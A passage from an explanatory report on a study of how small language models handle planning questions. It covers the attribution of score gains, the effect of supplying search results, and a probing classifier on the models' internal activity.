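| Model size (per unit of its logarithm) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning with note files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

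Scores on the search questions can rise even if the second ability stays flat. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 56.9% of the questions about which facts can become true, about twice the average of 28.5% in that condition. The formula can attribute such a rise entirely to the first ability. If the second factor stays at 0.6 and the first rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of a correct answer goes from 30% to 57%. So the finding that only one ability improves depends partly on the formula, and a different formula might attribute the gains differently. The second ability could also appear flat partly because some questions were too hard for every model. The average was about 3% on questions that ask for an action that can never become possible.

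Huang and colleagues then tested their interpretation by doing the search for Qwen3.5-27B. They gave it a complete list of the facts that can become true, without saying which one answered the question.

| Question type | Reasoning only | With the complete list | With a search program the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can become true | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Which facts every valid plan needs | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
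| Which action can never become possible (list of possible actions) | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

For the first type, the list clearly helped, and Gemma-4-12B improved by a similar amount. Filler text of the same length had no effect, and an incorrect list lowered the score by about 23 points. Search was therefore an obstacle on these questions, and a model that could use a correct list often couldn't produce one. When the model's own program searched correctly, it always gave the right answer, but most of the programs encoded the problem wrongly.

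The other two types don't support the interpretation nearly as well, because the search results barely changed the scores. On the questions about facts that every plan needs, the model's score rose more when it analyzed its failures and tried again, from 53.8% to 65.4%. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

There is also some evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when its internal activity contains the right information. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the Qwen3.5 models' internal activity. It was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgments of the same candidates were right 50% of the time. For questions about what an action changes, the classifier reached 88%. But the classifier learned from correct labels that the models didn't have, so its accuracy shows that the information was present without showing that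 the models could have used it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to whole plans. The test included no large commercial models, only models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the second ability also stays flat in the much stronger systems that solved every sliding puzzle. None of the questions asks for a complete plan, and classical problems have no durations or shared capacity. A scheduling test could use the same method by asking about parts of each instance as well as the whole. For the van instance, one question might ask whether the technician is free at hour 5 if C starts at hour 2, and another might ask for a start time that works for C. A model that answers only the first correctly can keep track of the technician but can't find a workable start time.
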